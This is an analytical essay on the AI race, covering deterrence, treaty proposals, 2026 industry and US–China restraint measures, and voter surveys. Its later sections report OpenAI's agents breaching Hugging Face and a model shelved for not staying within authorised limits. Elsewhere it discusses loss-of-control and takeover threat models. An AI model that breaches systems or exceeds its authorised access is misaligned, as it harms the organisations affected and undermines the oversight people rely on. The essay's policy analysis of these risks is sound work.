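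Talk of an AI race has become an argument against safety rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up oversight to stay ahead. Vice President Vance warned a 2025 summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The same year, OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". The House of Representatives also passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters defended as necessary to beat China, but it did not become law.

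Abiri replies that a lead is worth little if it disappears quickly. He cites figures in which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Permanently giving up safety rules for such a lead would be a bad trade. The figures measure performance on tests, however, and the United States may have a more durable advantage in chips.

Fear of extinction doesn't seem to drive most of these speakers. Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet, reported in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) that Trump has dismissed the idea that AI could take over the world. Politicians who think this way resemble the player who believes the risk is 20% or less, for whom racing is always better.

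Extinction warnings may have contributed indirectly to the race, because anyone who says that AI could end humanity also implies that it will be enormously powerful. A listener can believe in the power but reject the danger. Suppose racing also costs a fixed sum. At a 20% risk, a developer whose rival holds back gains 0.3 of the prize by racing, so it will race if the cost is below that. If warnings convince it that the prize is twice as large, it will pay up to twice as much to race.

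Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that AI developers and safety organisations have used both the arms race and speculative "existential" risks to justify putting unreliable AI into military systems. They contrast this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who helped invent modern risk analysis. Despite the nuclear arms race, Starr proposed that the risk from nuclear power should not exceed about 100 deaths a year per million people.

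A 10% chance of extinction spread evenly over a century is equivalent to about 1,000 deaths a year per million people, ten times Starr's limit. A regulator who accepted both numbers would have to stop the technology. Khlaaf and Myers West are right that some people cite the danger and then ask for faster adoption. But Scher and colleagues use the same kind of estimate to argue for a halt, so accepting the estimate doesn't require anyone to support a race.

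#### Is China racing?

The AI race may be partly imaginary. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the tight technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they think China's public statements and behavior don't suggest that it is trying to build superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from lighter rules. The US government has not always acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China.

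Public statements are poor evidence of secret plans, and China may be moving slowly for lack of chips rather than out of caution. But a false belief that China is racing could be self-fulfilling. In the two-player game, a developer who thinks the risk is 60% will hold back only if it is at least 67% confident that its rival will too. Extinction warnings raise the estimate of risk, but talk of a race lowers that confidence, so a government that hears both may race even though it is afraid to.

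#### Racing for the sake of safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the danger of losing control of AI is a reason for the United States to race. In his view, a country with a healthy lead could use part of that lead to spend extra months on safety when the systems became dangerous, and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength.

Armstrong's model partly supports this, because a larger lead lets the leader be more careful. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the plan requires China to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and then to accept American rules or lose power without intolerable harm. It also requires an American government that wants to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that under Trump. A country trying to widen its lead may also increase its rival's enmity, which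 in Armstrong's model cancels some of the benefit.

### Deterrence or a halt

People who take the danger seriously disagree about how to stop a race. When Dan Hendrycks announced the 2023 extinction statement, he pointed to nuclear cooperation. Two years later, Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang favoured deterrence. They wrote that voluntary pauses by industry cannot change the fact that governments see AI as a means to military dominance.

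Hendrycks and colleagues propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes a bid for superintelligence, its rivals are in danger because it could lose control of the system or use it against them. The rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by striking data centres. Because each state expects this, none makes a bid. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the arrangement more stable by announcing in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see what happens inside them.

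The threat of sabotage could restrain even governments that don't fear extinction, and it doesn't require anyone to agree on the probability of disaster. At a 20% risk, racing alone has an expected payoff of 0.8. If the rival has more than a 37.5% chance of wrecking the project, that payoff falls below the 0.5 each side gets when both hold back, so holding back becomes the better choice if the rival also holds back.

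Rendall and colleagues doubt that the threat would be credible. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear-armed country over something that looks like ordinary computing. Officials may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to act. If governments did take it seriously, they could misjudge each other's progress, because AI capabilities are much harder to count than missiles. A crisis could then end in war, and Taiwan, which makes many of the most advanced chips, is a likely place for it to start.

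Scher and colleagues would rather stop the race by treaty. Their draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and requires approval for runs above 10²². Some existing models exceed the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which used about four times that amount. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict some research, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips.

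Scher and colleagues admit that a halt would give up America's lead, delay useful technology and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They note that governments could support it for reasons other than extinction, such as fear of mass unemployment or an unstable balance of power. Rendall and colleagues raise a more basic problem, which is that algorithms will probably improve until people can build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A halt might therefore only delay superintelligence, but Scher and colleagues want that time for safety research.

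Deterrence and a halt both require rivals to monitor each other's data centres, because a state can't sabotage a project it doesn't know about and won't honour a treaty if it thinks others are cheating.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that governments start with an easier step, sharing what they learn about making AI safe, since none wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the two-player game, safety research that cut the risk from 60% to 20% would double what each developer gets from a race, from 0.2 to 0.4. But it would also make racing the better choice whatever the rival did, so shared research is safer when combined with a limit on racing.

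### What restraint amounted to in 2026

#### Companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right". Employees of AI companies also signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

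In an assurance game, each player has to believe that the others will hold back, and public agreement between three rivals can help create that belief. But Amodei's one unilateral promise was about inspection, which doesn't necessarily slow a race. A few days later, Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. If one large company doesn't join, the rest would again be holding back while a competitor races.

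Trump said that a smart president is all that is needed to rein in AI, according to a New York Times headline that Rendall and colleagues cite. On 29 September he nevertheless signed an accord with Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

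The accord's main product by early December was a timetable. Officials met the companies on 3 December and announced these dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal safety team, hires an external auditor and announces how it will monitor its models.
- By 31 January 2027, each company has minimum standards for its internal controls and aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

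An auditor who can report bad news would be useful, and companies that get used to audits may accept stricter ones more readily. But none of these milestones limits how fast anyone builds more capable AI, so a company could meet them all and still race.

#### Governments

The United States and China agreed in late September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun and the two countries were setting up a direct line to warn each other about serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's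 *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

On 19 November Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Chinese state media reported that Xi had spoken of ensuring "that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That aim is broader than the one Bessent described, and close to what people who fear extinction want. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the military agreement. The agreement also built on one from 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

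The competition continued in the same weeks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. At a single press conference, Trump announced "joint guardrails" with China and said that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). His administration calls AI "SI", for super intelligence.

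Bessent sees no contradiction here, and in a sense he is right, because two countries can race and still want to avoid an accidental war, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they set up their hotline. An incident channel and shared testing methods could become a similar early step towards limits on AI. So far, neither government has accepted a limit on its systems' capabilities.

### Estimates or incidents?

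Most of these steps came within three months of OpenAI's agents breaching Hugging Face in July. High extinction estimates, including Amodei's, had been public for years by then.

OpenAI's own restraint also followed problems it had observed. After the breach, it paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios. In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for release in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Delaying a flagship product probably costs a company more than signing a statement does. The White House accord reflects the same concern. Its December milestones include controls to make sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which describes the July breach much better than it describes extinction.

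Timing alone can't prove that the breach was the cause. AI had become far more capable, people were angry about jobs and data centres, and the United States held congressional elections in November. But message tests by a research firm also support that explanation. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened to arguments about AI.

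In late July, Engagious used a script that cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the Hugging Face breach. Most participants had never heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophic risk no longer seemed like fearmongering to them.

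This comparison is suggestive but not clean, because Engagious changed other parts of the script between the rounds and focus groups are small. Neither version seems to have relied on a numerical estimate, so the test compares famous people's warnings with an event. The result still fits the disaster research, in which people respond more readily to what they can see than to a forecast.

The warnings may still have helped people interpret the breach. Without years of discussion about AI escaping human control, officials might have treated it as an ordinary hacking case. Participants in the August groups did not need to have read any experts to see it as more than that, since they immediately compared it with films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*. Politicians and executives perhaps saw it that way because they had heard the experts for years.

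### Has AI risk become a party issue?

At the start of 2026, voters had not split along party lines over regulating AI. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a research group that opposes federal efforts to block state AI laws. Of those surveyed, 71% called AI "a big threat" or "concerning", and 8% found it exciting. About 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children, and both Trump and Harris voters strongly supported regulation.

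Toscano and Stone also randomly assigned a candidate's party and position, then asked people how the position would affect their vote. Trump voters favoured Republican candidates who wanted to make companies liable, and Harris voters favoured Democratic candidates who did. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who wanted to limit state regulation or speed up power plants for data centres, but Republicans in several of the states the survey covered in depth were more hostile to them.

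The survey mostly covered harms other than extinction, such as chatbots that encourage suicide. The item closest to extinction was an AI system that "goes rogue" and shuts down a power plant, for which 69% wanted companies to face major fines or penalties. A 2025 Pew survey also found that the parties hardly differed in general concern, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. But 54% of Republicans and only 36% of Democrats trusted the government to regulate AI well, a difference that may have more to do with who was president than with AI.

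The parties differ more in their reasons than in their policies. In the Engagious groups, participants supported six specific safeguards, including testing by the Department of Energy and an emergency off switch, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Conservatives accepted these measures grudgingly and disliked "more regulation" in general, while some liberals feared that companies would ignore the rules.

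Conservatives also worried more about China. Some of the men objected that nothing would make China restrain itself if the United States did. This is the problem in the two-player game, where one side holds back while the other races. Fear of China racing ahead led most of these men to want a binding international agreement, although politicians often use that fear to justify racing.

Politicians may yet turn AI into a party issue. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humanity could lose control of superintelligence. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared it and called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Trump had said at the Shenzhen summit that AI was "almost completely good" and that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation". If other Democrats follow Ansari while Republicans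 follow Trump, voters who now want much the same safeguards may start to judge those safeguards by which party proposes them.
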